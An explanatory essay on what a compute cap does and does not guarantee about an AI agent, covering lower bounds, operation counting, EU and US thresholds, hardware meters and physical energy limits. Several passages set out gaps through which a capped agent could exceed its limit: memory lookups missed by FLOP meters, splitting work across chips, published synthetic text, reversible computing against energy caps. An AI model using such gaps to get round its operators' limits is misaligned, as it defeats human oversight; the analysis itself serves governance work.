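# What a limit on computation guarantees about an AI agent's reasoning

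## What is a compute cap, and what counts as a guarantee?

A compute cap is an upper limit on the number of operations a system may perform, either over a set period or on a given task. An operation is one elementary step of a specified machine. For neural networks, people usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or a multiplication. Several researchers have proposed compute caps as a safeguard against very capable AI, hoping that limiting how much a system can compute will also limit how well it can reason and plan, and how much damage it can do. Parts of that hope rest on theorems, and others on conjectures or on how AI happens to work at present. Some of it is mistaken, because limiting the number of steps a program takes does not limit how well it uses them.

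An agent here is an AI system that works towards a goal by choosing its own actions over many steps. The running example is an agent whose operators allow it 10^25 operations in total at run time, after which it stops. That budget is about 2^83 operations, a form that is useful when a program has to search through combinations.

That much computation is available to buy today. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running a model perform very roughly 10^18 operations per second (*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, 2025). At that speed the budget lasts 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 5 × 10^24 operations for the training of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.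 The agent may therefore use about twice as much computation on its one task as OpenAI used to train that model.

### Programs, input size and growth

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an output, and a program is an algorithm written for a machine. The size of the input, usually written n, is its length, such as the number of digits in a number or stops on a delivery route. A cap's effect on a program depends mostly on how fast the number of operations grows with n. Growth is linear if doubling the input doubles the work. It is polynomial if the work grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (linear growth is the slowest case). It is exponential if each extra unit of input multiplies the work, as with 2^n.

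| Operations for an input of size n | Largest n within 10^25 operations | Largest n within 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| n² | about 3.2 × 10^12 | 10^13 |
| n³ | about 2.2 × 10^8 | about 4.6 × 10^8 |
| 2^n | 83 | 86 |

Raising the cap tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, increases the largest input the exponential program can handle from 83 units to 86, so the exact cap hardly matters for a program like that. The same increase lets the linear program handle an input ten times as large.

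A language model is a neural network, which computes its output through a long series of additions and multiplications involving billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training, and the operations used to do this are the model's training compute. Run-time compute, often called inference compute, is the computation the finished model uses when people run it. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass, and it produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write more, the system adds the new token to its input and runs the network again. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes this way before its answer. If one forward pass takes 10^12 operations, a run-time budget of 10^25 operations allows 10^13 tokens of thinking and acting. This budget does not limit how much computation was used in training.

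### For every program

A guarantee from a cap has this form:

> For every program that performs at most B operations, property P holds.

In the running example, B is 10^25. P might be "the program gives a wrong answer on at least one input of this size", or something that matters more to an operator.

The guarantee is strong because it applies to every program, including today's language models, their successors, programs that look nothing like a neural network, and programs that no person or machine will ever write. An evaluation of an AI system covers only that system, on the tasks the evaluators thought of. Nobody can establish a claim about every program by testing them one by one. There are 2^83 − 1 strings of at most 82 bits, so even if each test took only one operation, an examiner with 10^25 operations would run out before finishing the programs of 83 bits, which is about the length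 of ten characters of text.

A guarantee requires a proof that doesn't depend on how the program works. For example, suppose a program must decide whether a list of n digits contains a 0, and each operation can look at no more than one digit. If every digit is 1, the right answer is "no". Suppose the program gives that answer without looking at some position. If we change the digit there to 0 and run the program again, it will read the same digits, take the same steps, and answer "no", which is now wrong. So any program that is always right must look at all n digits when they are all 1s, which takes at least n operations. If the agent's cap is below 10^26 operations, no program it runs can always be right on lists of 10^26 digits. This holds even for programs no one has written yet, because the argument depends only on which digits the program has looked at.

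The proof finds, for each program, a list on which that program fails, but different programs may fail on different lists. No single list defeats every program, because the answer for any one list is "yes" or "no", and either the program that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" gets it right in very few operations. The same goes for any single question with a short answer, however hard. One of those two programs correctly reports whether a famous conjecture is true, even if nobody knows which, and some very short program prints your password. If a cap leaves room to print an answer, the count of operations alone cannot guarantee that this particular answer stays out of reach, which is why guarantees about solving problems concern whole families of inputs.

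People also mistake a limit on one method for a limit on a problem. Suppose the agent must find the shortest route for a van with 30 stops. The obvious program tries every order of the stops. There are about 2.7 × 10^32 orders, more than twenty million times the budget, so the cap rules out that program. The agent can still find the shortest route with a method known since the early 1960s, which builds the answer up from the best routes through smaller sets of stops. For 30 stops, this takes something like 10^12 operations, and the agent could do it ten trillion times within the budget.

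### What kind of lower bound

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a stated amount of some resource. The argument about the digit 0 gives a lower bound of n operations. A guarantee about unsolved problems has to rest on lower bounds, which vary a good deal in how useful they are to someone who runs a capped agent.

Some guarantees are unconditional because their proofs use only the definition of the machine. The bound for the list of digits is one of these. Others are conditional on a conjecture that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The best known such conjecture is P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find). If the conjecture turned out to be false, a guarantee built on it would lose its support. Conditional bounds are still reasonable to rely on for many purposes, much as banks rely on encryption,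 but calling one a mathematical certainty in a safety case would overstate it.

An asymptotic bound describes how the number of operations grows as n becomes large, but a cap is a single number, so the bound may not show whether a given problem exceeds the cap. For example, a theorem might show that every algorithm for some problem needs at least 2^(n/1000) operations once n is large enough. Although this growth is exponential, the formula gives only 1,024 operations at n = 10,000 and does not pass an agent's cap of 10^25 until n is around 83,000. The theorem may also apply only when n is far larger than any input that will ever occur. A guarantee about 10^25 operations therefore requires a concrete bound, with the constants filled in at a stated input size.

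Most lower bounds also concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. If the digits in the earlier list of 10^26 are random, a program that reads from the left will find a 0 after about ten digits on average. The worst-case theorem remains true, because the program still couldn't finish checking a list of all 1s within its budget, but the agent would answer almost every list in under a hundred operations. An operator who wants assurance about ordinary inputs needs a theorem about typical cases, and those are much rarer.

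### Steps, problems and decisions

A cap on steps applies equally to two programs even when one needs far fewer steps to do the same task. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n term by term, while another uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. Suppose only arithmetic counts, and each addition, multiplication or division is one operation however long the numbers are. With three operations, the first program gets as far as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The second can use three operations to find the sum of the first million numbers, 500,000,500,000, or of the first 10^25. Adding the first 10^25 numbers term by term would take all but one of the operations in the agent's budget.

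So it pays to keep apart three quantities that a cap might be hoped to bound:

- **Steps taken.** The cap bounds these by definition, provided that somebody counts them properly and enforces the count.
- **Problems solved.** This means the inputs on which a program gets the right answer within its budget. A cap bounds it only where a lower bound exists.
- **Quality of decisions.** This is how well the agent's actions score on some measure that people care about, such as cost, profit, or harm avoided.

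An agent can make good decisions without solving the underlying problem. If it always sends the van to the nearest unvisited stop, it needs only a few hundred comparisons to find a route that is usually longer than the shortest one but usually good enough to drive. Even an unconditional, concrete lower bound on finding the shortest route would not rule out this method. An agent can also use all 10^25 operations and then pick its action at random. Neither the number of steps nor the number of problems solved determines how good an agent's decisions are, and safety depends mostly on those decisions.

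### Who has proposed hard limits

People who propose compute caps for safety generally know that compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a system is. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. The draft treaty calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provides for yearly reviews, because better algorithms are expected to make it possible to build dangerous systems with less compute.

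Aguirre's 2025 essay proposes two limits: 10^27 FLOP for all the computation that goes into any output of a model, and 10^20 FLOP per second for the rate at which a system runs. The total covers training as well as run-time computation, and the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* include the training of every network that contributed to the output. The rate limit alone would not stop the agent in the standing example, which could complete its 10^25 operations at that speed in about 28 hours. Aguirre expects the two limits together to make a runaway to superintelligence unlikely. He does not expect them to stop human-level AI that could badly disrupt society, unless they are set quite low, and he allows that better algorithms may require lower limits or make the limits largely irrelevant.

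Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a lower cap. Their draft agreement prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. They believe the agreement would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it now, but their confidence depends on both the compute limits and the agreement's ban on research into better algorithms. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the same team writes that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, and that its thresholds are a gamble that 10^24 is too few with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts.

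That claim covers only the programs people know how to build, and the research ban is meant to keep them from learning to build more. This may well be a sensible bet, but it doesn't cover every program, as a guarantee would, and it isn't presented as a guarantee.

Proposals from late 2026 are more modest or limit something other than computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computation that goes into making its models more capable. It estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point where AI rapidly improves AI, and calls that "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover by AI systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would rather block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety than cap computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei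 pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

Amodei and OpenAI favour limits on what a system achieves, which could catch a system whose better algorithm keeps it under a cap on operations. MIRI's team would also like to limit capability directly, but objects that developers find out what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous one would already exist. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

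## What does a cap count, and how is it measured?

The number of steps in a computation depends on the machine that performs it. A calculation that takes 10^28 steps on one machine can take about 10^25 on another, so a cap has no definite meaning until someone specifies the machine and what it can do in one step.

### The linear speedup theorem

Theorists usually count the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with one or more endless tapes of symbols. At each step the machine reads the symbol under its head on each tape, looks up what to do in a fixed table of rules, writes, and moves each head by at most one cell. Suppose a Turing machine with at least two tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of size n. By the linear speedup theorem, for any number c, however large, another Turing machine with the same number of tapes solves the problem in at most

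> f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps.

The proof gives the new machine a larger alphabet, in which a single symbol stands for a block of m old symbols. The machine first reads the input and copies it to another tape in packed form, which accounts for the 2n + 3 steps. It then simulates the old machine m steps at a time. In m steps the old machine's head can't travel more than m cells, so everything it reads or changes lies in the current block or the two blocks beside it. The new machine takes four steps to read those blocks. Its table of rules lists what the old machine would do over the next m steps for every possible content of the blocks, so it needs at most two more steps to write the result. At most six new steps therefore replace m old ones, and any m greater than 6c gives the required speed.

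With c = 1,000, a computation of 10^28 steps on an input of a million symbols shrinks to at most 10^25 + 2,000,003 steps. This requires a block length of more than 6,000 symbols. If the old alphabet had three symbols, the new one has more than 10^2,800, and nobody could build such a machine. The work has moved from the steps into the table of rules, which a count of steps does not measure.

The speedup changes the total but barely affects how the total grows with the size of the input. For the exponential program in the first section, a machine a thousand times as fast raises the largest input the program can handle only from 83 units to 93. Changing the machine therefore affects lower bounds that describe exponential growth much less than it affects a cap of exactly 10^25.

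### Number formats

Real computers use the same packing trick on a modest scale. To multiply both 5 and 3 by 7, a program can write them as the single number 50,003 and multiply once. The answer, 350,021, contains both 35 and 21, so one multiplication replaces two. This works as long as the machine's numbers can hold all the digits, so a cap on operations also has to specify how many digits the numbers may have.

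AI chips mostly gain speed by using numbers with fewer bits (binary digits). Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so developers can often store weights in 16, 8 or even 4 bits with little loss of quality. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and some newer chips double the rate again at 4 bits. Sparsity, meaning that many weights are zero, complicates the count further. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the H100 can skip the multiplications that involve them. Nvidia quotes double the speed for this case, although the chip never performs half of the operations in that figure.

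US export controls adjust for number width with a measure called Total Processing Performance. It multiplies a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, without any bonus for sparsity, by the number of bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits. The EU's export list uses a measure of the same name and covers chips that score at least 6,000. From 20 November 2026 it also covers some data-centre chips that score at least 1,600, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

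For AI models, by contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the agent with a budget of 10^25 operations switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, equal counting still allows it 10^25 operations. If its operators weight each operation by its number of bits, the switch raises its limit to 4 × 10^25. The agent can then do almost four times as much useful work as before the switch, provided the 4-bit model is nearly as good.

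### Estimates from the size of a model

For language models, a simple estimate usually replaces an exact count. In a forward pass, the network multiplies each weight by some number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights on each token. This design, known as a mixture of experts, sends the token to a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the others idle. Only the weights in use, the active parameters, enter the estimate:

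> run-time operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two operations forward and four back give the standard estimate for training:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a mixture of experts, the parameters in this formula are again the active ones. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10^25.

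Suppose the agent runs on a model with 10^11 active parameters. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so the cap of 10^25 operations allows about 5 × 10^13 tokens, more than three times the amount of text in Llama's training data.

That figure assumes short inputs, because the formula leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each new token with earlier ones. A model with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, has roughly 10^11 parameters. When there are a million earlier tokens to compare, attention in its plainest form adds about 4 × 10^12 operations for each new token, twenty times as many as the formula counts. Many models have shortcuts for long inputs, but an agent that works for months on one task may still get far fewer than 5 × 10^13 tokens. Whoever sets the cap needs to know which design the agent uses before converting operations into tokens.

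### Estimates from chips and hours

The same total can come from the hardware. The European Commission gives the formula

> C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak number of operations per second for each chip, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips actually reach. One worked example is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. With a utilisation of 35%, the answer would be closer to 4.6 × 10^23.

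Utilisation also changes how long the agent's budget lasts. At 50% utilisation, a thousand H100s would take nearly eight months to use it up, twice as long as at their peak. A model that writes one token at a time for a single user often runs far below 50%, because the chip is idle most of the time while weights load from memory.

An estimate from the architecture covers the arithmetic the model requires. An estimate from chips and hours, with measured utilisation, covers what the hardware did, including crashed runs and repeated work. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later, and the Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of the count. Neither method is exact, and the guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25.

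Having both figures helps someone check a developer's claim. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission, discusses agreement between the methods as one way to verify declared compute, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU's rules and the former US rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

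### What the law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The developer may also argue that its model is an exception.

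The European Commission asks developers to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, it must add up their training compute. It can leave out the computation used for safety tests, failed experiments that only taught its researchers something, and publicly available synthetic training text.

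A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). The threshold may not last. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months, and reported in April that experts and EU governments had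 asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

US states set their thresholds ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect in January 2027. A 2023 federal executive order also required reports about large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

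These thresholds count computation used in training but not at run time. An agent allowed 10^25 operations can use them all for planning without adding to its model's legal total. But if the agent uses them to write text that its developer keeps private and trains another model on, they all count toward the second model's total, which reaches the EU threshold before that model's own training begins. If the developer publishes the text first, the Commission lets it exclude those operations. The exemption has a practical basis, because nobody can reliably tell synthetic text on the internet from other text, but it also gives developers an obvious way around the count.

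Osogami gives several reasons why a limit on run-time compute would be hard to define. Many copies of an agent can attempt the same task in parallel, perhaps with no information about one another. One run can store its results for another to use, so it's unclear where a run begins and ends. Some agents also keep learning while they work, so for them there is no distinction between training and run time.

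### Counting everything behind an output

Aguirre tries to avoid these gaps by starting from the output and working backwards. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, he defines the compute causal graph of an output as all the digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. The graph includes run-time operations, the training of every contributing model, and the preparation of the training data. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input. When it's unclear whether an earlier computation mattered, whoever does the count should assume that it did.

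Aguirre's total can differ greatly from the Commission's, especially for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the larger model has 10^11 active parameters and took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating 10^12 tokens of private training text with it takes 2 × 10^23 operations, and training the small model on that text takes another 10^24. Under the Commission's rules, the small model's total is 1.2 × 10^24, far below the threshold. Aguirre would also count the larger model's training, for a total of about 2.1 × 10^25.

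| Computation | European Commission | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Excluded | Included |
| Private training samples that a program rejected | Included | Included |
| Trial models that people rejected | Usually excluded | Excluded |
| Running the finished model on a task | Excluded | Included in the total for that output |

The exemption for human choices is hard to enforce. If a program trains 1,000 models and keeps the best, all 1,000 belong to the causal graph, because a different result for any of them could have changed which one was kept. If a person picks the highest of the same 1,000 scores, Aguirre's rule removes the other 999 models from the count, even though the chosen model is the same. He needs some exemption of this kind, because almost everything people write today has passed through a search engine or a spell-checker,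 and without a cut-off the graph would include much of the world's computing. But whoever does the count would have to decide how much a person must contribute before the tracing stops.

Shared work raises a different difficulty. Suppose someone spends 10^25 operations on a table of useful results and gives it to 1,000 agents, each of which then performs 10^22 operations of its own. The actual total is 2 × 10^25. Aguirre's definition charges the whole table to every output that depends on it, so each agent's total is slightly above 10^25 and the sum over all the agents is about 10^28. Splitting the cost of the table evenly would make the sum correct, but it would charge each agent only 2 × 10^22, even though the full table stands behind everything it does. The full charge suits a cap that is meant to limit how much computation goes into a decision. (How much such a table is worth to a capped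 agent is a separate question, which belongs with the theory of advice.)

A meter on the agent's own chips can't measure these totals, because most of the computation happened earlier and elsewhere. Developers would need to record where every dataset and stored result came from.

### What operation counts leave out

A lower bound supports a guarantee only if the cap covers the same kind of operation as the proof. The operation counted in the first section's proof about the digit 0 is looking at a digit, which involves no addition or multiplication. A meter that counts only floating-point operations would show zero for the entire search, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP would not stop the agent from checking 10^26 digits. A strict count of floating-point operations also omits whole-number arithmetic and comparisons, which code-breaking and many searches for the best route or schedule mainly rely on.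 California's law includes integer operations, which closes part of this gap.

Reads from memory matter for language models too. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a module called Engram at the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each position in the text, Engram uses the last few tokens to calculate an address in a large table and fetches the numbers stored there. It scales them down if they fit the context badly, then adds them to the network's internal state. Engram fetches the same number of entries per token however large the table is, so developers can add billions of parameters to the table without adding operations per token.

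Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with a mixture-of-experts model that used the same number of parameters and operations. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. On a test of finding several facts in a long text, the score rose from 84.2 to 97 with Engram. They found that with the lookups, the network's early layers don't need to reconstruct common names and phrases, which leaves more layers free for reasoning. They also stored a table of 100 billion parameters in the host computer's ordinary memory, outside the AI chip, which slowed the system by less than 3%.

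A FLOP meter would show the same reading for both models, although one is better. The effect has limits. When the team varied how they divided a fixed stock of spare parameters, the best results came from giving the table only 20–25% of it, and too large a share hurt performance. At the best mix, in one set of runs, the error in predicting new text fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109, or by less than 1%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime". When they instead added the table on top of a fixed network, performance kept improving as the table grew to about 13 billion extra parameters, the most they tried in that experiment. To cover this kind of gain, a cap has to limit memory reads, or the size of the memory, as well as arithmetic.

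### Exact meters

Ethereum, a blockchain that processes payments and runs programs, already enforces exact limits on computation. Every instruction has a price in a unit called gas, and the user who submits a program sets the most gas it may use. If the gas runs out, the program stops and its changes are undone, but the user still pays for the work. Under the prices Ethereum adopted in April 2021, an addition costs 3 gas, a multiplication costs 5, and the first read of a stored value costs 2,100.

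Ethereum's developers initially set that last price too low. In 2016, attackers greatly slowed the network with programs full of instructions that used little gas but made computers fetch data from disk. The gas limits worked as designed, but they didn't prevent the slowdown because the gas charged for those instructions didn't match the work they required. The developers responded by raising the charge.

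Ethereum can count exactly because many independent computers repeat every program and must agree on the result and the exact amount of gas used. Doing this for an AI agent would be very expensive, because even one independent check of its work would take another 10^25 operations. An operator who can't afford that has to trust a meter. Exact agreement is also difficult with floating-point numbers, because chips round after each addition, and two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. Ethereum avoids this problem by using only whole numbers.

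Today's meters are fairly crude. Cloud companies record chip-hours for billing, which is enough for a hardware-based estimate, but each company sees only its own machines. The H100 has internal counters for floating-point operations and memory accesses. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for a proper meter, but also the weakest against determined cheating, because software can access them and engineers designed them for debugging.

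A sturdier design would put small security circuits throughout the chip. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and would block essential functions without a valid licence. Ansari cites an estimate of fewer than 40,000 transistors per circuit, so 10,000 circuits would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another design, from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it and signs reports about its work. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret signing key and can also destroy the chip.

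When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, nobody had built a working prototype of an on-chip meter for governance. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 1 to 5 years for tamper-proof chips and rates their feasibility as medium. Ansari argues that regulators should settle for meters that reliably show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than wait for one that no government could break.

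Even a perfect meter on each chip would not by itself cap an agent. If an operator gave each of 1,000 chips an allowance of 10^22 operations, for a total of 10^25, the agent could still move to other chips when the allowances ran out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists this kind of task splitting as a remaining risk for caps built into hardware. The metering system would have to track which agent each chip was running and add up that agent's use across every chip. In Aguirre's example scheme in *Keep the Future Human*, any connected cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second, about the speed of the agent's 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to continue.

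Inspectors might also estimate operations from outside the chip, by measuring the electricity it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this for checking treaties. A few ordinary meters can record the power used by a whole data centre, but inspectors would have to subtract the share that goes to cooling, networking and other processors, and each subtraction adds error. If they measured only the AI chips, they would just need to know the energy used per operation, but the servers could need to be redesigned to fit a measuring device between each chip and the power supply.

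## Can limits on energy or time replace a limit on operations?

An operator who can't count operations reliably could instead limit the agent's electricity or running time, which ordinary meters and clocks can measure. An energy limit also covers the whole-number arithmetic and memory reads that a FLOP meter misses, since these use power too. Energy is therefore a reasonable proxy for operations on known chips. A guarantee would require a law of physics that limits how many operations any machine can perform with a given amount of energy or time. Such laws exist, but they allow far more computation than today's chips can perform with the same energy or time.

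### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. A simple example is a memory made of a tiny box, divided in half by a partition, with one gas molecule inside. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, the machine has to bring the molecule to the left half wherever it started. It can remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. Squeezing a one-molecule gas into half its volume at a constant temperature T takes kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The molecule has no more energy afterwards than before, so all of that work leaves the box as heat.

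The same holds for memories of other kinds, for a reason that Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains briefly. The laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. A bit that might have been 0 or 1 is 0 after erasure in either case, so the difference must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. That doubles the number of states the surroundings might be in, which raises their entropy by k ln 2. At temperature T, this means

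> heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing 10^25 bits therefore takes at least 29 kilojoules, or 8 watt-hours, about half the energy in a fully charged phone battery.

Real chips use far more energy than the Landauer figure. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, or 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation at peak speed. The newer B200 needs about 0.44. Idle time and the rest of the server raise these figures, so 1 picojoule is a fair round number. At that rate, the agent's 10^25 floating-point operations take 10^13 joules, or 2.8 gigawatt-hours, roughly the electricity 260 American homes use in a year. This is about 350 million times the Landauer figure.

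The comparison isn't exact, because a floating-point operation involves many operations on single bits. If one multiplication erases about a thousand bits in the chip's logic gates, which is a rough guess, the minimum energy for the whole budget rises to 8 kilowatt-hours, and the chips still use 350,000 times as much.

This gap makes Landauer's principle a poor basis for a cap. An operator who assumes only that each operation erases at least one bit must limit energy to 29 kilojoules to be certain that no machine exceeds 10^25 operations. Present chips can perform about 3 × 10^16 operations with that much energy. For the model in the previous section, with 10^11 active parameters, that is enough for about 140,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. If the operator instead allows the full 2.8 gigawatt-hours, Landauer's principle permits 3.5 × 10^33 erasures.

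In practice, an operator would set an energy limit based on the efficiency of existing chips, and would have to revise it as chips improve. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, used about 2.4 picojoules per 16-bit operation. A B200 can perform more than five times as many operations with the same electricity.

### What experiments have found

For five decades nobody could test the principle, because the heat from one bit is so small. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the first successful experiment, published in 2012. The memory was a microscopic bead held by laser light in one of two neighbouring wells. The physicists lowered the barrier between the wells, tilted the trap so the bead ended up in the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. The slower they did this, the closer the average heat came to the minimum, kT ln 2. In 2016 another team flipped a tiny magnetic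 bit and released about 44% more heat than the minimum.

The figure of kT ln 2 applies when the memory has the same amount of room in each of the bit's two states. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the experiments, describes a trap with wells of unequal size, where the average work of erasure can fall below kT ln 2. The underlying law still holds, because a bead that ends in the larger well has more possible positions, so the memory takes up some of the entropy that would otherwise go into the surroundings.

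Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that erasing a bit in a limited time takes more work than Landauer's minimum, and that the extra work is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so halving the time doubles it. A useful computer has to be fast, so it can't run right at the minimum.

Erasing a bit slowly doesn't always bring the heat down to Landauer's minimum either. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues measured the heat of erasure in a cell of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025). A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and their device could count the electrons one at a time. They repeated the erasure 1,998 times at room temperature, slowly enough that speed didn't add to the heat. The cell still gave off more heat than the minimum at every setting, and the excess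 was larger when the erasure was more reliable.

This happens because the energy of a capacitor has only one low point, which the voltage can move but never split in two. A stored 0 or 1 is therefore always out of balance, unlike a bead that can rest indefinitely in either of two wells. Erasure begins by letting the charge run down to the middle, which wastes the same energy whether it happens quickly or slowly. Shimizu and colleagues think the constraint probably applies to most modern electronics, since nearly all of it consists of transistors and capacitors. That would give a tighter bound than Landauer's for present technology, but the bound wouldn't necessarily apply to machines built in other ways.

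Some engineers are already trying thermodynamic computing, in which random thermal motion carries out part of the computation and the answer is read from the state the system settles into. In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit on a combination of energy, time and error for such machines. The same amount of energy can therefore produce a quick, rough answer or a slow, precise one. The most efficient way to control the machine requires knowing the solution beforehand, so they also designed nearly optimal methods that don't, and demonstrated them on inverting matrices.

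### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat that a computation must release when it loses information, but a computation doesn't have to lose any. An ordinary AND gate does, because it returns 1 only if both input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by taking three bits and flipping the third only when the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate restores all three. The step is logically reversible, meaning the output determines the input, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for it.

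In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any program can run using only steps that erase nothing. The machine keeps a record of everything it would normally erase, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record. This only about doubles the number of steps. But the record for 10^25 steps, at one bit each, would fill more than a trillion one-terabyte drives.

Bennett later found a way to save memory at the price of more steps. The machine stores occasional snapshots of its whole state, and clears the ones it no longer needs by recomputing them in reverse. To advance by two stretches of the program, it runs the first stretch, runs the second, and then undoes the first, which makes three stretches of work for two of progress. It can treat each pair as a single longer stretch and repeat the trick, or combine more than two at a time. For a program of 10^25 steps, the choices look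 like this:

| Stretches combined at each level | Steps performed | Snapshots stored at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 4 × 10^39 | 84 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10^31 | 226 |
| 100,000 | about 3 × 10^26 | about 500,000 |
| 10^25 (keep everything) | about 2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

With half a million snapshots, the reversible machine does only about 32 times the original work, but the extra steps all count against a cap on operations. A reversible agent would therefore get less done than an ordinary one under such a cap, while an energy limit might hardly restrict it.

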